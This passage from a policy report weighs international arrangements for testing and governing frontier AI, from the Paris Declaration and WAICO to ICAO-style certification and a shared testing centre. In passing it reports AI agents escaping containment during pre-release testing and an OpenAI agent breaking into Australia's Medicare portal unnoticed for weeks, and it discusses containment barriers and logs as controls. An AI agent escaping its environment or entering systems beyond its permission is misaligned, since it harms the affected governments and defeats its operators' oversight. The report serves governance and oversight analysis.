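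BetaKit counted six countries and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It also noted that Google and Meta had not signed. Some companies that signed are not frontier developers in the usual sense. Synthesia, for instance, makes AI videos, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models.

The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they name the Network as one body that could make results easier to compare. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test tools and results. This would improve on the Network's joint exercises, two of which did not identify the model behind each result. However, whoever runs a test can probably decide which findings are too sensitive to publish.

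Developers commit to tell others about their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, a period that tests before release usually miss. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone notices that the model should be stopped, and OpenAI had no record of the Medicare break-in for weeks after it happened.

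The commitments on outside testing and incident reports are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company can continue as before. On incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of sharing information promptly and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and they set no deadline or recipient for reports. The declaration would not have obliged OpenAI to warn Australia, which did not sign it.

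*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thought the text lacked enforcement power. The criticism is fair, because there are no penalties or inspectors. A voluntary text can still be useful if outsiders can check whether the signatories have kept their commitments. The repository is the best candidate for such a check, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and what the companies have put in it.

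### Containment standards and an incident registry

Scientists made a narrower request in an open letter in October, asking for containment standards and a registry of incidents. Containment means the barriers that keep an agent inside the environment its operators chose. Typical barriers are a blocked internet connection, passwords that expire quickly, and software that stops a run when the agent does something forbidden.

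Standards for these barriers would apply before a model is released, when most of the summer's known escapes took place. They might also be easier to agree on than standards for models, because an inspector can check whether a test environment has an open connection to the internet without deciding how dangerous the agent inside it is. But a barrier that contains one model may fail against a more capable one, so developers would have to retest the barriers for each new model, preferably with outsiders acting as attackers.

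A registry would help mainly with failures that are rare at any single company. If 12 developers each saw the same kind of escape once a year, each might treat its own case as an isolated fault. A registry would receive an average of one report a month, and its staff could see the pattern. The OECD's monitor cannot do this reliably because it collects news stories. A registry would need reports from the companies with enough technical detail to identify a common cause, so it would also need rules about who may read them.

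OpenAI has proposed building international standards on the work of national institutes. This could start without a treaty, and the institutes already have some of the necessary staff and methods. It would also benefit OpenAI, because meeting one agreed set of tests costs a developer less than meeting a different set in every country. That benefit is not a reason to reject the idea, but if the standards stayed voluntary, a developer could help write them and still withhold from testing a model that might do badly.

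### What Washington and Beijing want

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Associated Press reported in February 2026 that 117 countries voted to appoint the UN scientific panel and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

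The objection is partly practical, because treaties take years to negotiate and change, while AI models change every few months. A global body could also give China a say over American companies, and inspectors might leak trade secrets. The objection is also about sovereignty, because the administration does not want foreign governments to decide what American firms may build.

Supporters of international rules reply that other countries currently have no say over models that affect them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. He welcomed both WAICO and the Call for Control. The American export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, lends his argument some support.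 Even without global governance, one government's decision restricted a company and affected users in nearly every country within hours.

The practical objection, which is harder to answer, is that a treaty listing permitted models or setting test scores would soon be out of date. The treaty could avoid this by setting only procedures, such as who reports an incident and how quickly, and leaving technical standards to specialists. This would do little to satisfy an administration that objects to the loss of sovereignty.

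China presents itself as the champion of countries that fear being left behind. President Xi Jinping called WAICO an answer to the Global South and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. He also wants AI to stay under human control. According to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), he opposes stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others.

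That last demand is also about chips. The United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips since 2022 on national security grounds, and a rule against "stretching" national security would make those controls harder to defend. China's offer to developing countries is still real, and American officials have offered them little comparable through a multilateral body. But Chinese officials have not said foreign testers may examine unreleased Chinese models, so their support for global governance includes little verification so far.

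The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on a dialogue. Washington called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned their next exchange by November.

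The United States and China could share an incident channel without accepting each other's standards or inspectors. If an American company's AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation could stop officials in Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. The channel would also connect the two governments with the most authority over frontier developers, but it would help Australia only if Washington chose to pass on a warning.

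| Initiative | Members | Functions | Money | Legal force | Access to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Standards, compatible systems, open-source AI | No published budget | Treaty, with no reliable evidence that it is in force | None so far, though China has authority over its own firms |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Requests for tests, incident sharing and a possible UN institution | None | None | None |
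| Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | Common evaluations, published findings, shared warnings | None | Political commitment | Voluntary, from the companies that signed |
| US–China dialogue | Two countries | Talks and an incident channel | No common budget announced | Political commitment | Each government has authority over its own firms |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

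A proposal from 2023 tries to give international standards some force without putting companies under a global regulator. Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call it jurisdictional certification. It would work in four steps:

1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards for how a country must regulate civilian AI.
2. Its auditors check whether each country has suitable laws and enforces them.
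3. The organisation certifies the countries that pass. It does not certify individual companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that used such AI anywhere in their supply chain. They may also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

A developer would deal only with its own regulator, so its trade secrets could stay in its own country. Each country could choose its own laws as long as they met the minimum. Members would apply pressure through trade, so the organisation would not need the power to fine anyone.

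The pressure on uncertified countries to comply grows as more countries join. Suppose an uncertified country exports AI products worth $50 billion a year and loses profit equal to 10% of any sales that a ban blocks. If certified countries buy a fifth of those exports, the ban costs the country $1 billion a year. If adequate regulation would cost it $2 billion a year, it has no financial reason to comply. Once certified countries buy half of the exports, the loss rises to $2.5 billion and complying becomes cheaper than losing the sales. The first members have the hardest task because they give up useful products before they have much influence over other countries.

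Trager and colleagues take the idea partly from civil aviation. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's certificates for aircraft and pilots if the rules behind them meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, has audited governments since the 1990s to see whether they meet those standards.

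ICAO's auditors do not inspect airlines on the world's behalf. They ask a government hundreds of questions about its aviation laws, the training of its inspectors, how it licenses airlines and what it does when it finds a fault, and they look for evidence behind the answers. The main score is simple:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers / applicable questions × 100%

A country with 600 satisfactory answers out of 800 scores 75%. This score can hide a dangerous gap, so ICAO also publishes a warning if a government fails to deal with an immediate risk.

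Other countries can use an audit's findings to put pressure on the audited country, as they did with Thailand. An ICAO audit in early 2015 found serious problems with how Thailand licensed its airlines, and Japan and South Korea then restricted new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO issued a public warning in June. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), after its own assessment, stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand checked its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. The FAA did not restore the country's rating until April 2025.

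ICAO provided much of the information, and countries with attractive markets imposed the penalty. The case also weakens the American objection to global rules, because the United States has judged foreign governments' aviation oversight since 1992 and restricted airlines from countries whose oversight it found inadequate. The FAA does make these decisions itself, without taking orders from ICAO, but members of an AI certification system would keep the same freedom if the organisation only published its findings.

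A certified regulator can still make bad decisions. The FAA was among the world's most respected aviation authorities when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, after leaving part of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. An AI certification system would need a similar right to suspend recognition quickly, since a country with excellent laws could still miss a dangerous model.

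AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, which has a registration number and has to land somewhere. A company can use a foreign model to design a car part without leaving any trace in the part, so customs officers could not enforce a ban on every product whose supply chain involved uncertified AI. A narrower ban on selling access to the models themselves would be more practical. Exporters could still challenge it under world trade rules, and the members would have to argue that a safety or security exception applied.

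Auditors would have checked whether American law required developers to search their logs for intrusions and tell affected governments. They could have recorded the missing requirement before the Medicare incident, but only the United States could have added it to the law.

### A coalition of middle powers

Under another proposal, which could start without a global organisation, middle powers (countries with sizeable economies that do not lead in frontier AI) would pool their testing facilities and let a developer sell in their markets only if it submitted its models for testing. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described a related aim at Davos in January 2026, saying that like-minded democracies should not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers".

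The joint laboratory needs market power behind it, because otherwise it would mostly test models that anyone can use. If countries used their market power without a joint laboratory, they could end up with a dozen national tests, which would give developers good reason to resist.

Pooling would be fairly cheap. If ten countries each paid £10 million a year, they would have a budget of £100 million, about 50% more than the British institute reportedly has. They could divide the work by risk and by language.

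The market condition needs many countries to adopt it, because a developer that could afford to leave one small market would lose much more by leaving ten. The 24 countries that signed either the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration produced about a quarter of the world's output in 2024, according to World Bank figures, almost as much as the United States. That would be enough to bargain with, but none of them has promised to close its market to untested models.

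Several things could break such a coalition. Its members depend on American chips and cloud services, and the US government could respond to a sales ban with tariffs or export controls. A developer could offer its best model to the first member that dropped the condition. Germany and Spain could not easily adopt separate rules, because the EU regulates general-purpose models centrally, so the Commission would have to lead. If a developer restricted a model to American customers, as Anthropic did during the dispute over British access, the coalition could not test it.

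The members could reduce the temptation to defect by starting with a smaller condition, such as requiring the test only for government contracts, because each state already decides what its hospitals and ministries buy. A developer that refused the test would lose some revenue, while ordinary users would keep their access. The coalition would have less influence over developers, but a dispute with Washington would also be less damaging.

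### The meetings in 2027

Two international forums could take these ideas further in 2027. One is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every UN member. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and plans to meet in New York in 2027. The Dialogue could discuss the institution proposed in the Call for Control, but it has no power to create one or to require anything of a developer.

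Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in the same year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc reported in September. The G20 has the right members for this because it includes the United States, several signatories of the Call and the Paris Declaration, and five of the first countries to sign the WAICO agreement (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa). But the G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding law, and the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg.

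A testing body with access to unreleased models would probably be too ambitious for such a group. Members could instead agree to name a contact point in each country and pass on reports of serious incidents within a fixed number of days. This would require much less of the United States and China, which have already agreed to an incident channel between themselves. Britain could propose a similar channel that includes the other members, with each government free to withhold details that would help an attacker.

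## Which design features transfer to AI

Governments that want a new AI body can borrow from the nine arrangements in the table, the first five of which concern AI. The arrangements differ most in who controls the material that testers need. Governments run most weather stations and influenza laboratories, but private companies hold the best AI models.

| Arrangement | Source of money | Access rights | Who tests | Who judges | What members receive | How rules change |
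|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Each member pays its own costs | None over developers | National institutes | Each government | Shared methods and results | Members agree on guidance |
| British access to American models | British government | Voluntary agreements | Britain's institute | Developers decide on release | Early findings | New agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Legal powers over models on the EU market | The Office and outside experts | European Commission | One regulator for 27 states | EU legislation; a code of practice |
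| AI risk reports | Mainly Britain and UN bodies | None | Nobody; scientists review evidence | The writers and panel members | Assessments | New editions; UN resolutions |
| Global bodies proposed in 2026 | No published budgets | None, or voluntary | Nobody yet | Undecided | Mostly promises of training and shared findings | Undecided |
| Weather centre | Contributions by national income; EU programmes | Free exchange of basic observations | The centre | National weather services | Forecasts, computing, training | Council vote |
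| Nuclear monitoring | Assessed contributions | Safeguards agreements; a network of stations | Inspectors and analysts | IAEA Board; individual states for test explosions | Assurance about rivals | Extra protocols that states can refuse |
| Chemical testing | Companies and governments | Regulators require tests before sale | Inspected laboratories | National regulators | Results they need not repeat | Consensus on guidelines |
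| Influenza network | Governments; manufacturers for pandemics | Countries send samples | National and WHO centres | National regulators | Vaccine strains, some pandemic vaccine | Strain choices twice a year |

In most of these arrangements, testers do not make the final decision, and governments accept foreign tests more readily when the two roles are separate. The EU AI Office is the main exception, because the Commission can both evaluate a model and restrict its sale.

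How an institution is funded depends largely on the equipment it needs. Weather forecasters need one very large computer, so the weather centre's members share a budget. Influenza scientists need laboratories near patients, so each government mostly pays for its own. AI testing is somewhere in between, because computers and secure rooms can be in one place, but graders must know the language and law of their own country.

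The chemical industry is the closest match on access, since private companies hold the products there too. Unlike most AI developers, chemical companies need approval before they can sell their products.

### A shared testing centre for eight countries

Assessed funding works when every member regularly needs something that would be too expensive to produce alone. *First Cray in Europe* (2026) puts the price of the weather centre's first supercomputer at about $8 million in 1978. Sixteen countries split the cost using a formula based on the size of their economies. Members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, contribute about CHF 1.2 billion in total for 2026. Estonia's share is 0.17%, or CHF 2.1 million, while France pays CHF 160 million.

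AI testing meets the condition on cost. Suppose the eight countries in the Network other than the United States set up a centre with £100 million a year. It might spend £40 million on 200 staff, £40 million on computing power, and £20 million on secure buildings, translators and human graders. These amounts are assumptions. The table splits the total among the eight countries in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024, using rounded World Bank figures, and compares each share with the £66 million that Britain's institute reportedly spends.

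| Member | GDP, trillions of dollars | Share of budget | Payment, millions of pounds | Payment as a share of a British-sized institute's budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Japan | 4.03 | 23.2% | 23.2 | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 3.64 | 21.0% | 21.0 | 32% |
| France | 3.16 | 18.2% | 18.2 | 28% |
| Canada | 2.24 | 12.9% | 12.9 | 20% |
| South Korea | 1.87 | 10.8% | 10.8 | 16% |
| Australia | 1.75 | 10.1% | 10.1 | 15% |
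| Singapore | 0.55 | 3.2% | 3.2 | 5% |
| Kenya | 0.12 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 1% |

Each country would still need a few people of its own to check the results and advise ministers. If a national team cost £5 million, the eight countries would spend £140 million in all, against £528 million for eight laboratories the size of Britain's. Much of that saving is theoretical, because most of the countries would probably never build such a laboratory. The centre would mainly give them tests they would otherwise go without.

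The case is weaker for a country that would be content with a small institute. The American institute reportedly costs $10 million (about £7.5 million) a year, and six of the eight members would pay the centre more than that. Britain would gain least because it already has a large laboratory. It could ask for credit for the staff and software it lent to the centre, but the other members would have to agree on their value.

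Three members could also do serious damage by leaving. If the budget stayed the same, Japan's departure would raise the other members' bills by 30%, Britain's by 27% and France's by 22%. Each increase exceeds the one-fifth at which the weather centre's treaty can force it to dissolve. If the United States were a member, the size of its economy would make it owe about 63% of the budget, and its withdrawal would raise the other members' bills by about 170%. The United Nations caps the largest share of its regular budget at 22%, and an AI centre would need a similar limit.

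To test unreleased models, the members would also need contracts or laws that gave the centre access.

### Testing together, deciding separately

The weather centre can let its members issue their own warnings because one country's decision rarely harms another. If Greece closes its schools before a storm and Italy does not, each country mostly bears the consequences of its own choice.

For some AI risks, countries can share a test and still make their own decisions about the result. If a joint test finds that a model leaks personal data, Canada could keep it out of hospitals while Japan allows it there with extra safeguards. Separate decisions don't work for hacking, because an attacker can use a model in a country that permits it against computers in a country that bans it. For such dangers, governments need both a shared test and an agreement on what the developer's home country must do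 after a bad result.

Many governments could not run the tests themselves, so a shared centre would have users. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 40% had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. The conference is Chinese-led, and its report warns against reading the sample as a ranking.

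Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would pool testing, large training runs and computing power while each keeps control over how it uses AI. The idea fits the weather centre's division of labour well. However, most of the proposal concerns industrial policy, and the hundreds of billions of dollars it calls for would go mainly to computing, energy and chips.

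### Checking testers and rewarding those who share

A proficiency test needs an organiser who knows the right answer and a penalty for participants who get it wrong. AI organisers could partly meet the first condition by planting faults in open-weight models, but they cannot yet meet the second. A chemical laboratory that fails loses its designation and no longer receives real samples to analyse, whereas an AI institute would lose only some prestige.

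The World Internet Conference suggests starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, then gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. Proficiency tests could come between these steps. A government might recognise results only from institutes that had passed, so failing would have real consequences.

Offering benefits in exchange for virus samples worked in the influenza network because countries held viruses that others needed, and because contracts made promises of vaccine binding. Most countries have no comparable leverage over AI developers, but some supply essential equipment. American chip production relies on lithography machines, optics, memory and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

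Advocates disagree about how to use this position. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million, seeks work on how such countries can build leverage and use it to make AI safer. Brookings argues that they should not use their supplies to apply pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation. Brookings is more convincing, because a country that withheld chip-making machines would hurt its own manufacturers first, and the United States could retaliate by restricting processors or cloud services.

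An exchange that helps both sides would be safer. The shared centre could offer a developer one test instead of eight if the developer guaranteed early access to its models by contract.

### How fast institutions and models change

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that combines more than 50 tests of AI capability. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows how many times the lead would change at that pace during several institutional tasks.

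| Task | Time taken | Changes of leading model |
|---|---|---:|
| The Network's pilot test | Three to seven weeks | Up to 1 |
| The Network's test of agents | At most about five months | Up to 3 |
| WAICO, from proposal to signing | One year | 7 |
| Amendment of the weather centre's treaty | Five years and two months | 38 |
| Weather centre, from draft treaty to regular forecasts | Seven years and eight months | 57 |
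| ToxTracker test guideline | Nine years and eight months | 72 |

Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change, even one within the margin of error, so the number of clear advances is lower. Even if only half of the changes mattered, 36 of those would still have happened in the time the chemical guideline took.

Treaty bodies can change their rules faster when their founding text leaves details to the members' council. The member governments of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) adopted its financial regulations in November 1975. Those regulations had reached version 14 by March 2026, while the treaty has changed only once. In December 2025, CERN's council revised how it calculates contributions and used the new method for the 2026 budget.

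These councils have such freedom because their purpose is narrow. Governments know that a weather centre will not use a new financial rule to ban a product. They would be more cautious with an AI body that could lower the capability threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, since this might stop a company from releasing a model. A treaty could therefore let technical staff replace test questions at any time, but require a two-thirds vote of members to change a threshold.

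Some tasks are too urgent to wait for a vote. When a developer reports that its agent has broken into a foreign server, a duty officer must be able to warn the affected government that day. Staff also need standing authority to start testing a model when it arrives, because the company may release it within weeks. If a test reveals a serious danger, the director should be able to tell all members without first asking the developer's home state for consent. The treaty or contract has to grant these powers before anyone knows which company a warning or test result will embarrass.

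Decisions on membership, money, record-keeping and the centre's purpose can take longer.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the easiest for laboratories to test jointly. Laboratories can download identical copies, remove the safeguards and repeat one another's work without asking the developer. This is why the Network's institutes used them so often. But once people have copied the weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from sale, but this does not delete the copies people already have.

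If one country allows a developer to publish a model's weights, people in every other country can get them too, so national decisions are no longer effective after release. A shared centre would be most useful before publication. It should test versions that its own staff have retrained to be harmful, because criminals can retrain the model in the same way once the weights are public.

The World Internet Conference proposes releasing models in phases, depending on their capabilities and risk of misuse. A developer might first give a model to security researchers, then let customers use it over the internet, and publish the weights only if no serious problems emerged. The conference also suggests keeping records of downstream use and redistribution. These records would cover companies that openly build on a model but would miss criminals who copied the weights, since they would not register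 their copies.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. If a centre found a dangerous ability in a new closed model, governments might have about four months before an open model had it too. This estimate is rough because Epoch's index measures general capability, and a particular ability could spread sooner.

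Without American cooperation, a centre could test frontier capabilities only after a delay, because every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. The delay would be about four months if the centre could test only open models. If it had access only to Chinese developers, the delay would average seven months, according to a separate comparison by Epoch AI.

Even this limited access may not last. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 2025) expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once open models reach dangerous levels. Withholding weights would reduce the risk of misuse, but most foreign testers would lose the only strong models they can examine without permission.

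### Models used only inside the developer

Conditions of sale do not apply to a model that its developer is using only internally, as OpenAI was with the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Testing such a model just before release may be too late.

Rules for internal models need triggers that apply whatever the company plans to do with the model. They could require a developer to notify its regulator when it starts a very large training run, and to arrange an outside test before it first gives a model internet access. Only the developer's home state could fully enforce these rules, since the computers and staff are usually on its territory.

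Outsiders would also need a way to check that the company complied. The World Internet Conference distinguishes three levels of verification: comparing a company's records with its commitments, testing how the model behaves, and using technical checks to confirm what is running. For technical checks, it suggests exploring hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and privacy-preserving audits, which answer a limited question without revealing the underlying data.

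For example, developers could log every outside server their agents contact, in a record they cannot edit. The Australian government could then ask whether any agent had reached the Medicare portal on a certain date and receive only a yes or no, without learning anything about OpenAI's other research. If the answer were yes, Australian staff would know which logs to examine, but they would not have proof of an intrusion, since agents also visit public websites for ordinary reasons.

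This would have helped only if Australia had suspected a break-in and asked. To find break-ins that nobody suspects, the developer would have to search its own records and report what it found. An agent might also escape through a connection that the records did not cover. Nuclear inspectors face a similar limit, since their cameras show only the rooms they are installed in.

### Building a model together

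Some proposals would avoid the access problem by having states develop a model of their own. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to combine their computing power, researchers and data. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. They project that the most expensive training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and that the computers for it will cost more than $20 billion.

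*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. On average, it would cost roughly a hundred times as much per year as the testing centre above. Representatives of the member states would keep control, and two independent expert boards would publicly review its aims and any decision to scale up or deploy a system.

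Joint ownership would guarantee access to the joint model. Testers could study its weights, training history and every failure, and might learn what to look for in other models. But they would still know little about the latest OpenAI or Anthropic model. The project would also add another frontier developer to the race, with its own risk of accidents and theft. It would be poor value as a way to monitor existing companies, though governments might want it for economic reasons.

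### How to limit the security risk

Each additional laboratory with a copy of a model is another place where it could be stolen. If each site had a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft among *n* sites would be 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 15% for eight sites, and 98% if all 193 UN members held a copy. The 2% is an assumption, and real security varies greatly, but many copies would be dangerous even if each site were fairly careful.

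Most states do not need a copy. A joint body could reduce the risk in several ways:

- It could keep the model at one or two secure sites, and members could send their testers there.
- It could give most members the findings and the advice on defence, but not the prompts that got around the safeguards.
- It could assign biological and cyber tests to separate teams, so that no single employee had all the dangerous material.
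- It could log every question a tester asked and end access when the test was over.

Two sites would be a sensible compromise. On the same assumption, the chance of a loss would be about 4% a year, and each site could check the other's results. A single site would be slightly safer from theft, but nobody could independently catch its mistakes. Keeping the weights on the developer's own computers would lower the risk further but leave testers dependent on the company.

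Petropoulos and colleagues suggest tiers of membership, so that an institution can admit more countries later while protecting sensitive technology. Its first members would come from the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland. Tiers make sense for security, but a country in the lower tier has to act on findings it cannot check. An AI centre could reduce this problem by letting each such country choose a scientist to watch the tests and confirm that the summary of the results was fair. These scientists would go through the same security checks as other staff.

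### A small club or a UN body

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) objects to rules that "small cliques" of countries write for themselves. It proposes a platform under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly and some authority to oversee members. Countries would gradually accept binding duties through conventions. A UN platform would give states without an AI industry a voice from the beginning, which a club of eight would not.

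The platform's suggested emergency powers are harder to imagine in practice. They include joint procedures for suspending risky experiments, halting the use of a model and freezing financial flows. The report cites WHO's emergency committee as a precedent, but that committee only advises WHO's director-general, whose recommendations to governments are not binding. A power to halt a company's model would go much further. If the UN Security Council had to enforce it, the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers.

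The conference's 2026 report is more practical, recommending cross-border contact points, deadlines for responding to incidents, and joint exercises. It finds that fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed have stable arrangements for such cooperation. Contributors came from foreign universities and from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. But the report does not represent the position of any country or institution, so it does not commit any Chinese developer to admit foreign testers.

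The United States may resist smaller groups too. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. The draft warns that countries cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was WAICO, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica, but the wording could cover a testing centre run by American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Japan and South Korea have both signed Pax Silica and would pay about a third of the eight-country centre's budget. If the United States demanded that they choose between the two, the centre could lose £34 million of its planned annual budget before it opened.
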